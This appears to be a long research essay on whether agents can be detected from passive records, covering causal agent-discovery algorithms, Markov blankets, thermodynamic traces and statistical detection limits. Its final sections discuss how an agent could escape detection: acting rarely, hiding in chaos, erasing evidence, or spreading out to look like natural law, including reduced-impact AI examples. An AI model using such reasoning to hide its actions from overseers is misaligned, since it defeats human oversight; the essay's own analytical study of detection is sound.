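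Foresight of this kind can leave traces, such as scaffolding that is useless by itself but that a builder puts up because the arch will need it later. Selection can't favour a change for the sake of a future benefit. Such traces aren't conclusive, though, since populations sometimes pass through slightly harmful changes by chance, and natural stone arches form when softer rock wears away beneath them.

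An investigator can also check whether selection could have operated at all. Selection needs things that copy themselves, with differences that the copies inherit. It is therefore a direct rival explanation for a rabbit, but not for a car, which doesn't reproduce.

But selection also explains the car indirectly, because it produced the people who made the car. A baseline that includes everything selection leads to would include beavers, engineers and cars. An investigator who keeps selection in the baseline but removes people has already decided that people are agents, so the circularity objection is strongest here, and no calculation can remove it.

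### What a better forecaster would expect

How improbable an outcome is also seems to depend on what someone knows. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* examines what this means for defining optimisation as pushing the world into improbable states. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years ahead, so it is unclear how improbable its impact was. A good enough forecaster would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded, so it is also unclear whether the definition would make Elon Musk a weak optimiser.

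A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. The reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the result scores 11 bits. The score is the same for someone who was 99 per cent sure that the robot would succeed, because it depends on what would have happened without the robot. If that person becomes more certain that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the score goes up.

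The baseline should use everything we know except what we know about the suspected agent. Suppose the public gives a new company a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding and a better forecaster gives it an even chance. If the forecaster is more optimistic because the founder is exceptionally able, the baseline should leave that out. If the reason is that almost any company would have succeeded in that market, the baseline should include it, and the company's success then scores about one bit.

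Yudkowsky used checkers to argue that a predictable solution can still require optimisation. Programmers have written a program that provably plays the game correctly from the usual starting position. If a predictable solution required no optimisation, playing perfect checkers would require none either.

The critic in the discussion wasn't satisfied, because a world without the robot exists only in somebody's mind. The reply was to set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one. This makes the comparison a matter of fact, but two rooms are never exactly the same. If somebody knew every detail of the untended room in a deterministic world, its probability of becoming tidy would be 0 or 1, and the robot's score would be infinite or zero.

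The result therefore still depends partly on the investigator, who chooses which rooms count as similar. Once the investigator has chosen, for example, student rooms left alone for a week, the proportion that become tidy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The same comparison gives the asteroid an enormous score, because without it there would be no crater. Calling this optimisation stretches the word too far, since an asteroid nudged off course doesn't turn back towards the place it would have hit. One reader of the asteroid essay, though, accepted that the asteroid optimises.

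### Thermostat or engineer

Suppose a room stays at 20° all winter. It would have gone cold without its thermostat, there would have been no thermostat without the engineer who designed it, and no engineer without her parents and teachers. If each of these was necessary, removing any one of them would have left the room cold, so they all get the same score.

The asteroid essay asks the same question about the Bible. The book might count as an optimiser because the world would be different without it, or the credit might belong to its authors. Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game.

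One answer to the question about the Bible was that credit needn't add up to 100 per cent. Each link in a ten-link chain is fully responsible for holding it together, which makes 1,000 per cent. This is correct, and the total can also be zero. If a room has two thermostats and either could keep it warm, removing one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though removing both would let the room go cold. The totals vary because each score measures how much the outcome depends on one part, not that part's share of a fixed whole.

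The regress is less serious for someone who only wants to know whether there was an agent, because they need to find only one link that qualifies. Kenton and colleagues use a test that can help, which is whether something would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects. A writer would have written a different text if the intended readers had spoken another language, but a finished book has the same words whoever opens it. In their example of the altered heater, the engineer passes the test but the thermostat alone doesn't. Her teachers presumably fail it for this room, since they would have given the same lessons whatever happened there.

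Deep Blue and its programmers both pass the test, so there is no need to choose between them. The machine would have chosen a different move in a different position, and the programmers would have written a different program for a game with different rules.

### A definition without a circle

An investigator can define "too improbable" without mentioning agents by listing particular mechanisms and describing each in physical terms. The list might contain waves of a certain height, a magnet at a certain temperature, or copying with errors for a certain number of generations. The score is then

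score against the list = the lowest value of −log₂ P(at least this good | mechanism), over all mechanisms on the list

If the list of mechanisms contains independent spins and a cold magnet, 64 spins pointing up score 1.03 bits, because the cold magnet explains them best. Adding a mechanism can lower a score but never raise it, so a high score may fall if someone discovers a new mechanism.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) has a similar restriction. It measures intelligence by how much probability a system puts on valid results that are rare under a baseline, and the measure is defined only once someone has specified the task and the baseline.

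No such list can show that an outcome is too improbable to have happened without an agent. That would require a complete list of agentless mechanisms, and deciding what belonged on it would require the agency detector that Demski described. A complete list would also explain every possible record, just as the mixture of all computable processes did. The list therefore needs some restriction, such as a penalty for long descriptions or a requirement for independent evidence that a mechanism was operating at the time.

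A high score against the list leaves two possible explanations, an agent or a mechanism that nobody has thought of. To favour the agent, the investigator still needs a likelihood ratio. If waves leave half of all rows on a beach sorted, a sorted row can favour an agent over the waves by at most a factor of two.

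## Whether a record is enough without experiments

Someone standing on the beach could test what the waves do to the pebbles by scattering the pebbles and coming back after a few tides, but someone with only a photograph can't. Scattering the pebbles is an *intervention*, which means setting part of a system from outside to see what changes, and nobody can intervene in past events.

Shmi compared a finished record to a video that people can wind back and forth. Watching the same events again may help a viewer notice more, but it never shows anything that wasn't in the recording. The most direct tests for agents need a different kind of rewinding, in which someone goes back to an earlier moment, changes something and lets events run on from there.

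A complete record is sometimes enough to detect an agent's influence without experiments. Anyone who has the full starting grid of a Game of Life and knows the rule can delete one pattern, run the rule again on a computer and compare the two histories. This method isn't available for a log of room temperatures or a layer of old stone tools, because nobody has the full state or knows everything that acted on it.

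### Two systems, one record

Suppose a log gives the width of each pipe in a drainage system and the width of the plug in it, and every pipe and plug is 30 centimetres wide. A worker may have measured each pipe and cut a plug to fit, or the plugs may have come from a machine that only makes 30-centimetre plugs. Such a machine is no more an agent than the rock that Kenton and colleagues imagine blocking a pipe by accident. The worker and the machine would have acted differently only if a pipe had been another width, such as 40 centimetres. Since none was, they would leave identical logs however many pipes there were, and the likelihood ratio between them is one.

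Variety in the pipes helps, but it may not settle what caused what. Suppose the log covers 100 pipes of two widths:

| | Small plug | Large plug |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pipe | 45 | 5 |
| Wide pipe | 5 | 45 |

Workers may have chosen plugs to suit the pipes and got one in ten wrong. Or the plugs may have come first, and builders may have chosen pipes to suit them with the same error rate. Both accounts predict exactly this table, but an experiment would distinguish them. If someone had made all 100 pipes wide, about 90 plugs would have been large on the first account and about 50 on the second. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes inferring causes from passive observation as a much more challenging problem than learning them by intervening.

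### A definition built on experiments

Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent depends on this kind of experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The worker qualifies but the machine doesn't, because only the worker's plugs would be wider if the pipes were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

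0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, left becomes the better choice. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. If both things change, right is best again:

| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually goes where it meant to | Choose right | Choose left |
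| Mouse usually slips to the other side | Choose left | Choose right |

Kenton and colleagues describe such changes by giving every variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's rule for choosing is the mechanism for its decision. In most physical systems, changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, the law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A mouse that wants cheese is an exception, because its rule for choosing changes when the slipperiness of the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes.

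The algorithm looks for exactly that kind of break:

1. List the variables and their mechanisms.
2. Hold everything else fixed, vary one item, and see whether another responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Do this for every pair.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, stop the variable at the start of the arrow from affecting anything further. If the response continues, something may care about that variable for its own sake.
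4. Now stop the variable at the end of the arrow from affecting anything. If the response disappears, the variable was responding because of its effects.
5. When an arrow passes both tests, label the variable at its start a goal and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse's rule responds to where the cheese usually is, and still does after step 3, because nothing further depends on getting the cheese. The response stops if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. Getting the cheese is therefore a goal. The rule also responds to the ice, but only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, but no mechanism responds to another, the algorithm reports no agents.

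The experimenter's changes have to last. An experimenter who moves the cheese for only one trial, after the mouse has settled into a routine, learns little about whether the mouse can adapt. Leaving the cheese in its new place for many trials gives the mouse a chance to learn, and the experimenter then has to watch long enough to see the new routine.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. The first is that every agent responds optimally to every change and breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order. The second is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The third is that only decisions respond to other mechanisms in the way that steps 3 and 4 test for. The last two are that each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to one agent, and that each agent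 has a decision that can affect one of its own goals.

The last assumption fails in some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithm counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's reward, while Bob's choice affects Ann's reward. Ann may still have a reason to choose carefully, because Bob may respond to her policy. But the algorithm classifies her choice as a chance event.

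The result also depends on which variables the experimenter lists. The later abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". A common design for a learning program has an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the reward each action will bring. When the program is described in full detail, the algorithm finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser description would show one agent pursuing the reward, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) has since proved that this description is a valid simplification of the detailed one. Both descriptions give the same answer to whether any agent was at work.

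A harder objection is that the answer can depend on whether one includes the system's creation, as it did for the thermostat and its designers. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained program whose policy no longer changes is generally not an agent, but that the program and its training process together are.

One reader of the paper compared three such programs. The first always goes left, because the cheese was always on the left in training. The second detects the cheese and heads for it. The third is a language model in a simulated world, which detects that gravity has become weaker and works out a new way to move. None of them is still being trained, but the third adapts to a change in what its actions do. Whether the definition counts it depends on whether its reasoning is treated as part of a fixed policy or as the process that chooses the policy. The latter interpretation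 is better, because the reasoning changes the model's behaviour when its actions have new effects.

Counting the creation process is often useful for detecting past agents, because it can lead an investigator from a thermostat to its designers. The drawback is that it also includes natural selection.

A record of 250 slips in 1,000 trials is good evidence of how slippery the ice was. But if the ice and the cheese never changed, no number of trials would show how the mouse would have responded to a change. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their paper argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination, and could be anything, if nobody can change it and people know it only through the events it governs. This goes too far for the ice, but it is much closer to the truth for the mouse's rule.

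### Prodding a suspect

The reader who answered Shmi suggested a simpler experiment for finding an agent that is content with things as they are. The experimenter disturbs the surroundings and watches for a reaction, especially one in which a small part returns a large part to its earlier state, as far as the remaining usable energy allows. Each disturbance that draws no reaction rules out the goals that would have called for one.

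Suppose someone suspects that an unseen caretaker looks after a greenhouse. They swap two pots, and nobody swaps them back. If a caretaker who cared about the order of the pots would put them back 90 per cent of the time, this result divides the odds of such a caretaker by ten. Three independent swaps that nobody reverses divide the odds by 1,000. But the swaps aren't independent if the caretaker was on holiday for all of them, and unreversed swaps are no evidence against a caretaker who cares only about the temperature.

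A reaction is also not conclusive evidence of an agent. If the investigator opens a vent and something closes it, a simple circuit could be responsible, just as Flint's tree regrows a branch without anyone deciding that it should. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the investigator would also reverse the vent's controls to see whether whatever closed it learns how to close it again. Neither test can detect an agent that never reacts.

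### When nature does the experiment

Kenton and colleagues assume access to experiments and leave open when observation alone would be enough. The most promising substitute for experiments is an unplanned disturbance. For example, a storm can open a vent just as a person can, and a long record may contain many storms.

Suppose the mouse has gone right on 100 nights while the cheese was usually on the right. A fixed habit and a search for cheese predict this equally well. Then a shelf collapses, and from that day the cheese usually falls on the left. Over ten later nights, after it has had time to learn, the mouse goes left on nine. If each hypothesis predicts the mouse's choice correctly on 95 per cent of nights, the search is now favoured by 19⁸, or about 17 billion, to 1.

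That is overwhelming evidence against the habit, but a mouse that simply moves towards the smell of cheese would also have gone left. A change in the ice would distinguish this reflex from the search. If the ice made the mouse usually slip to the side it didn't choose, a mouse following the reflex would still head left, while one that had learned what its choices do would head right. So the best records contain several disturbances, including some that change the effects of actions.

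Even then, the mouse might have succeeded by repeating whatever had worked before. *Causality in the human niche* notes that some learning programs adapt well without any internal model of the world. Whether such a learner expects its actions to work depends partly on what we mean by "expect".

The disturbance must also be independent of the suspected agent and of anything else that could explain the response. If the mouse brought down the shelf, or the collapse also blocked the way to the right, the investigator can learn much less from the comparison.

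Repeated cases can replace a sequence of disturbances, since pipes of different widths show how the plugs vary without anyone changing a pipe. But the record may contain only the successes. Ten pipes of different widths could each be blocked by a rock of matching size even if nobody chose the rocks, because smaller rocks would have washed through and larger ones would never have got in. The investigator therefore also needs to know about the rocks that didn't get stuck.

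### Working out what came first

Statistics can sometimes recover the order of events from a record that has no dates. The standard methods, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, start with a list of variables chosen in advance. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and considers every variable that can be defined on them.

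The smallest example has two yes-or-no variables, so it can be applied to the pipes. Suppose most of the pipes are narrow:

| | Small plug | Large plug |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pipe | 72 | 8 |
| Wide pipe | 2 | 18 |

Ten per cent of plugs don't match their pipes, whether the pipe is narrow or wide. Grouped by plug, the mismatch rate is 3 per cent for small plugs and 31 per cent for large ones. The mismatch is independent of the pipe but not of the plug, which suggests that the pipe came first and the plug was chosen to fit it, with occasional errors.

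Garrabrant makes this exact by treating each outcome as the result of several independent factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is a strictly smaller part of the other's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The pipe's width is independent of whether the plug matches, so their histories have no factors in common.
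2. Anyone who knows the plug's size and whether it matches can work out the pipe's width. The pipe's history must therefore lie within the other two histories combined. Since it shares nothing with the history of the match, all of it lies within the plug's.
3. By the same reasoning, the history of the match lies within the plug's. It contains at least one factor, because some plugs match and others don't.
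4. The plug's history therefore contains everything in the pipe's and something more, so the pipe comes before the plug.

This method fails on the earlier table, which has equal numbers of narrow and wide pipes. In that table, the mismatch is independent of both the pipe and the plug, so the method would imply that each came before the other. The method relies on such independence not being a coincidence of the numbers. With real data, an investigator would also need far more than 100 pipes to be confident that the two error rates were equal.

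Knowing the order isn't enough to identify an agent, because a wax cast also comes after its mould and copies it with occasional errors. Garrabrant's more speculative remarks on agents are more relevant. Garrabrant proposes that an agent's model of the effects comes before its decision, and the effects themselves come after. The model is a coarser version of the effects, which the agent uses to take them into account when deciding. In a record, this would look like a rough version of the outcome that existed before the actions that brought it about, such as an architect's sketch of a house.

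Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows from the data, let alone decide quickly. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach into an alternative to causal graphs that can handle variables at different levels of detail, including variables that completely determine one another.

### Looking inside

Some records include a system's internal activity, which can show what it intended separately from what it did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined changes to the environment with an examination of the model's internal activity, from which the researchers decoded its beliefs about the grid and its plans for several moves ahead. They could then compare its behaviour with what it apparently believed. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may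 be sensible given the agent's mistaken beliefs about the grid, and a record of movements alone wouldn't show the difference.

Before looking inside, an investigator has to find where the inside is. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* tries to do this with unlabelled data, a table of numbers changing over time with no indication of what any of them measures. It looks for a *Markov blanket*, a set of inputs and outputs through which all influence between a system's inside and its surroundings must pass. The program works like this:

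1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest by how much they reveal about one another.
3. Test whether each group's inside is independent of the outside, given its inputs and outputs. Allow a small leak, since no real boundary is perfect.
4. If the test fails, try again with fewer groups.
5. Label the variables in each group as inputs, outputs or internal states.

Zarncke tested the method on simulated agents with simple rules. When agents shared resources or interacted, the program soon merged them into one. It also needed many observations and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It identified several solar panels in different places as a single agent when they responded identically to the sun. Zarncke says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data, and that prodding a system to see whether it evades would be a promising alternative. According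 to the Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke*, one aim of the project is to help regulators detect agents without relying on what their designers say.

The solar panels also show that a boundary isn't enough to identify an agent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes another algorithm for finding bounded objects in raw data, including objects that move, and warns that the number of possible boundaries, or blankets, grows extremely fast with the number of parts. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies that approach to a cup, whose blanket is its surface. These methods can list candidates, but another method is needed to distinguish agents from objects like cups.

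Zarncke suggests looking for memory. An internal variable counts as memory if its earlier values help predict the system's next internal state, even when the system's present inputs, outputs and other internal states are known. A variable that merely changes slowly can also look like memory. The program doesn't yet include a test for memory.

Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can never be an adequate test of agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so results don't reliably show ability. Systems that behave alike may also work quite differently inside. They add that if behaviour is the only evidence anyone accepts, it becomes the definition of agency.

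Their alternative condition is that a system's activity must change its own processing rule. The output at step *t* is R*ₜ* = T*ₜ*(I*ₜ*) plus noise, where I*ₜ* is the input and T*ₜ* is the current rule. The next rule, T*ₜ*₊₁, depends on both T*ₜ* and R*ₜ*. They call such systems Class III. Class I systems react without memory, and Class II systems have memory but a fixed rule.

Kagan and colleagues illustrated the classes by simulating a thermostat, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each one a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and repeatedly measured how strongly the output followed the input over four-second stretches. The strength stayed constant for the thermostat, levelled off for the ordinary memristor, and rose as the signal sped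 up for the self-adjusting one.

This result is less decisive than it seems, because a fixed filter that passes fast signals more easily would also respond more strongly as the signal sped up. A better check is to return to an earlier speed and see whether the response is still the same. The condition also fits poorly with the idea of an agent as something that selects actions for their expected effects. A self-adjusting memristor meets the condition, although hardly anyone would call it an agent, and a chess program that plans every move but never learns would seem to fail it. Kagan and colleagues claim that the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so only the chess program is a problem for them.

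Their measurements need only a series of inputs and outputs, so an investigator could make them from an old log if the inputs happened to vary enough. For example, two winters with nearly the same weather would show whether a heating system responded to the same cold in the same way the second time.

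## Whether an agent can act without leaving evidence

An old log can reveal an agent only if the agent's actions affected the log and the effect survives. Shmi thought that agency must always be detectable in retrospect. Whether this is true depends partly on physics, which determines what traces an act leaves and how long they last, and partly on statistics, which limits how faint a trace anyone can recognise.

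### Footprints, craters and a fried egg

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained traces by their orderliness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Fork Asymmetry and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* illustrates his reasoning with a footprint on a beach. By the second law, the entropy of an isolated system, which is roughly its disorder, tends to rise. A beach on its own therefore wouldn't produce a footprint, so finding one is evidence that something from outside once interacted with the sand. This reasoning doesn't establish that an agent was involved, since a crater is evidence of a meteorite in the same way.

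The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2022), in *Memory and Entropy*, sets out three conditions that are together enough for traces to form:

- Two systems are mostly separate and interact only occasionally, like walkers and sand.
- One of them is hotter than the other, or has more energy in some comparable sense.
- The one that takes the mark is slow to settle back into equilibrium.

When a stone falls into a pond, the ripples soon fade as their energy turns into heat in the water. A crater on the Moon forms in much the same way but can last billions of years before erosion wears it down.

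The energy condition matters for weak agents. If the stone had no more energy than a typical water molecule, it would make no ripples, because its effect would be indistinguishable from the molecules' ordinary jostling. But a photon with negligible energy can leave a mark on a photographic plate, because the plate's grains are already poised to change. A very weak agent can therefore leave a lasting trace if its surroundings are in a similar state.

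The philosopher David Lewis thought that events leave so many traces that the present over-determines the past, meaning that many separate sets of traces would each guarantee, given the laws of nature, that an event had happened. Elga illustrates this in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* with Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. Five minutes later there is cooked egg on the pan, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has a video of it. If Lewis was right, covering up an act completely would be extremely hard, because someone who wiped the video would still have to remove the egg, the memory and every other trace.

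Elga shows that traces of an event don't guarantee that it happened. Suppose that by 8:05 Gretta has cracked an egg into a pan, she remembers doing it, and a video shows it. If the laws of nature are deterministic, we can shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards from there. The egg would return to its shell only if vibrations in the pan and the air were precisely coordinated, and the shifted molecules spoil that coordination. The resulting past obeys the laws, but nobody cracks an egg in it. Instead, the egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and gradually un-rotted, and Gretta's memory and the video came about through similar flukes.

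The laws of physics allow traces of an event that never happened, but such a past is extremely improbable. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) gives this improbability as the reason records are trustworthy. Elga's argument is also little help to an agent that wants to hide, because it shows only that traces can exist without the event, and the agent needs its actions to leave no traces.

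If the laws of physics are reversible, two worlds that differ in what an agent did can never become identical, so the complete state of the world always reflects what the agent did. But Elga's example shows that this is hard to exploit, because an investigator who ran the laws backwards with a few molecules out of place would reconstruct the wrong past. In practice, investigators have to rely on traces they can recognise without such a calculation.

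### How records decay

*Noisy Records* defines a record as a pattern whose connection to some aspect of the past stands out against noise, meaning all the irrelevant influences on the pattern. A footprint in mud is a record as long as its outline is clearer than the mud's general unevenness. Noise accumulates and eventually erases the pattern.

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, describe how a system's present state loses information about its past exponentially fast if the system changes at random with fixed probabilities, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't run in cycles. Suppose a boundary stone either has a chalk mark or doesn't, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that this changes. After 10 years, the stone is about 10 times as likely to have a mark if it started with one as if it didn't. After 100 years it is only 1.3 times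 as likely, and after 500 years the two probabilities are practically equal.

Extra copies help a lot. If somebody originally marked 100 stones, and the stones change independently, the marks left after 100 years will typically favour that history over one in which no stones were originally marked by about 34 to 1. With 1,000 stones, the ratio is over a quadrillion to one. Sober and Steel point out that evolution makes such copies. An ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two.

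Some information survives indefinitely. *The Telephone Theorem* states that information gets through a very long chain of influences only if every link preserves it perfectly. On an enclosed beach, waves soon mix up a sorted row of pebbles, but the number of pebbles stays the same if none break, arrive or leave. Someone who brought in ten stones would therefore leave a more lasting trace than someone who sorted the existing ones, provided there was a record of how many there had been.

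A result also reveals less about its past if it would have come about anyway. Suppose every member of a population of 100 now has a trait. If the trait spreads only by luck and there are no new mutations, this outcome is 20 times as likely if everyone had the trait at some past time as if 5 per cent did, however long ago that was. If carriers have a 10 per cent advantage in reproducing, it is only 2.6 times as likely, because the trait would often have taken over from a small start. Sober and Steel trace the principle to Darwin, who noted that the fins of whales and fish are poor evidence of common ancestry because fins are useful for swimming.

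Optimisation tends to erase evidence of what came before it, because when a process reaches the same target from many starting states, the target shows little about which one it started from. If the laws are reversible, though, that information must still exist somewhere.

### Where the disorder goes

An Alignment Forum post by Daniel C lists three ways an agent can put part of its world in order under reversible laws. The agent can release waste heat, store the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already shares with whatever it is ordering.

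Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, illustrates all three. Suppose a wall with a small door divides a box in half, and each of 100 gas molecules is in the left or right half. A demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and closes it when one approaches from the right, until all the molecules are on the right.

A molecule on the right may have started there, or the demon may have let it through, and the gas looks the same either way. Under reversible laws that difference can't disappear, so the 100 bits that distinguished the possible starting arrangements must now be outside the gas.

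Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, follow those bits through each step. Let *x* be the original arrangement of the gas:

| | Demon's memory | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Blank | *x* |
| After measuring | *x* | *x* |
| After sorting | *x* | All on the right |
| After clearing the memory (ruled out) | Blank | All on the right |

The demon can erase *x* from the gas because its memory holds another copy. But it cannot also clear the memory, because then every possible *x* would lead to the same final state. The description length of the memory and gas together therefore stays at about K(*x*), which is about 100 bits for a typical jumble of 100 molecules.

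Physicists have built small versions of the demon. *Realization of quantum Maxwell's demon with solid-state spins* (2017) describes one with a single bit of memory. The demon reduced the entropy of one particle but had no effect on a second, because its memory was full. In *Observing a quantum Maxwell demon at work* (2017), the experimenters measured the complete state of a demon's memory. In principle, an investigator could therefore read what such an agent had stored, provided the memory had not decayed or been cleared.

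*Noisy Records* objects that heat would keep disturbing a one-molecule memory, so it could never be a reliable record, and argues that this is the real reason the demon fails. Reliable memory needs redundancy. If noise flips one bit in ten, storing each bit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. An agent that depends on its memory therefore has a reason to keep spare copies, which also make the memory easier for an investigator to read.

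The demon can clear its memory if it releases heat into its surroundings. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes this reset as the step that completes the demon's cycle. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Sorting the eight pebbles removes 15.3 bits of disorder, so a child who then forgot the original order would have to release at least 4.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A child's body gives off more than a billion billion times as much heat every second.

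Heat is easy to notice at first but doesn't last. A mug of tea that starts 60 degrees warmer than the room, and loses half the difference every half hour, is within a tenth of a degree of room temperature in under five hours. Daniel C adds that waste heat may have some structure when it leaves the agent, but mixing with the surroundings destroys that structure. An investigator may learn from the heat that something used energy, but only by arriving before it disperses.

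An agent that already knows where everything is can skip the measuring step. If the demon starts with *x* in its memory, it can sort the gas without releasing heat or using more memory. This method is the hardest to detect because the memory contains *x* both before and after the sorting, and *x* by itself looks like 100 random digits. It is evidence only for someone who has another record of the gas's earlier state and can see that the two match. But unless *x* was simple enough to calculate, somebody must have measured the gas earlier, and that measurement may have left traces.

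The size of the trace also depends on how simple the original mess was. Daniel C notes that if the original arrangement had a pattern, the demon can store a compressed description of it. An agent that tidies such a mess therefore needs less memory, and needs to release less heat if it later clears that memory.

Heat is weak evidence of an agent, because waves also produce heat when they sort shingle. A detailed description of how the stones lay before they were sorted is stronger evidence, because waves don't leave one. It isn't conclusive, though, since a camera left running on the beach would contain the same information.

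### The smallest detectable push

Even when traces survive, they may be too faint to recognise. A test for an agent can go wrong by reporting one that wasn't there (a false alarm) or by overlooking one that was (a miss). Let P be the probability distribution over records without the agent, and Q the distribution with it. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no record could come from both. For every possible test,

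false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

Let A be the set of records for which the test reports an agent. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), so the two add up to 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]. By definition, Q(A) − P(A) can't be larger than the total variation distance between P and Q, so the error rates add up to at least 1 minus that distance. The best test reaches this minimum by reporting an agent whenever the records are more likely under Q than under P.

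Suppose an agent shifts a fair coin's chance of landing heads from 50 to 51 per cent. For one flip, the total variation distance is 0.01, so the error rates add up to at least 99 per cent. Ignoring the record and guessing would give 100 per cent. More flips help, but slowly:

| Number of flips | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 32% |
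| 27,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |

In *n* flips, the agent adds 0.01*n* heads on average, while the standard deviation from chance alone is √*n*/2. To keep both error rates at 5 per cent, the averages with and without the agent have to be 3.29 standard deviations apart:

0.01*n* = 3.29 × √*n*/2

This gives *n* ≈ 27,000. By then the agent has added about 270 heads, and the test reports an agent if more than 50.5 per cent of the flips are heads.

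A push one tenth as strong takes a hundred times as many flips, or about 2.7 million. If a quarter of the entries in the log have since switched at random, the bias halves and the investigator needs about 108,000 flips. All these figures assume that the coin is exactly fair without the agent. If it might naturally land heads 51 per cent of the time, no number of flips will show whether the agent acted.

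An agent that acts only when it matters is much harder to catch. Suppose it fixes one toss out of 1,000 because that toss decides who wins an election. If the investigator doesn't know which toss was important, the false positive and false negative rates of any test add up to at least 98.7 per cent. Even if the investigator does know, the sum is at least 50 per cent, because the toss had an even chance of landing that way by chance.

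### Weak and contented agents

A weak agent can be detected if its influence continues for long enough in a consistent direction. A push that is invisible in 1,000 flips is obvious in 100,000. The reader who answered Shmi expected both weak and contented agents to be undetectable even in principle, which is too pessimistic for weak agents.

Chaos can make an act untraceable even if the act affects the future. Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* describes an AI that builds a paperclip inside a box. An hour later, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, and a chaotic cloud of antimatter gas around the box scrambles any small effects. Building the paperclip may still make some difference to the future, but nobody could trace that difference back to the paperclip without untangling the chaos.

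Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* defines a lack of impact as a lack of evidence. If a thorough search of the Earth and the solar system after 50 years finds no evidence that Mr Y ever existed, he probably had very little impact. I doubt this holds in a chaotic world. Mr Y's movements could affect which storms happened decades later without making storms any more common, and the search would find nothing unusual. He could also be very active for 49 years and spend the last year removing the evidence. Light that left the Earth in the first year would still carry evidence of him, but it would be far outside the solar system by the time of the search.

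If a contented agent never acts on anything the record covers, the total variation distance between the distributions of records with and without the agent is zero, and no test of that record is better than guessing. For example, after a quiet night, a yard looks the same whether or not a watchman was there.

An agent that watches its environment without changing it still has to observe it. Observing copies information into the agent's memory, and the agent must either keep that information or eventually erase it, which releases heat. A record of the environment alone will miss the agent, but a record that also covers the agent and its immediate surroundings may contain evidence of it. An agent satisfied enough to stop observing would not leave even this evidence. The other way to detect a watching agent is to disturb the environment and see what happens.

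Keeping things as they are can take continual work. An agent that holds a chaotic insect population at a constant size may be content with things as they are, but its influence is obvious. *Detecting agents and subagents*, however, suggests that a good *satisficer*, an agent that settles for a result that is good enough, should never show up as a powerful agent.

### Spreading out to hide

The reader who answered Shmi also joked that a very smart agent might spread itself so widely that people would mistake it for a natural phenomenon such as the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives many particles their mass. Suppose an agent makes every coin in the universe land heads 51 per cent of the time. Physicists would measure the 51 per cent and treat it as a law. They would have no place without the agent to compare it with, and every record would be equally probable whether the cause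 was an agent or a natural law.

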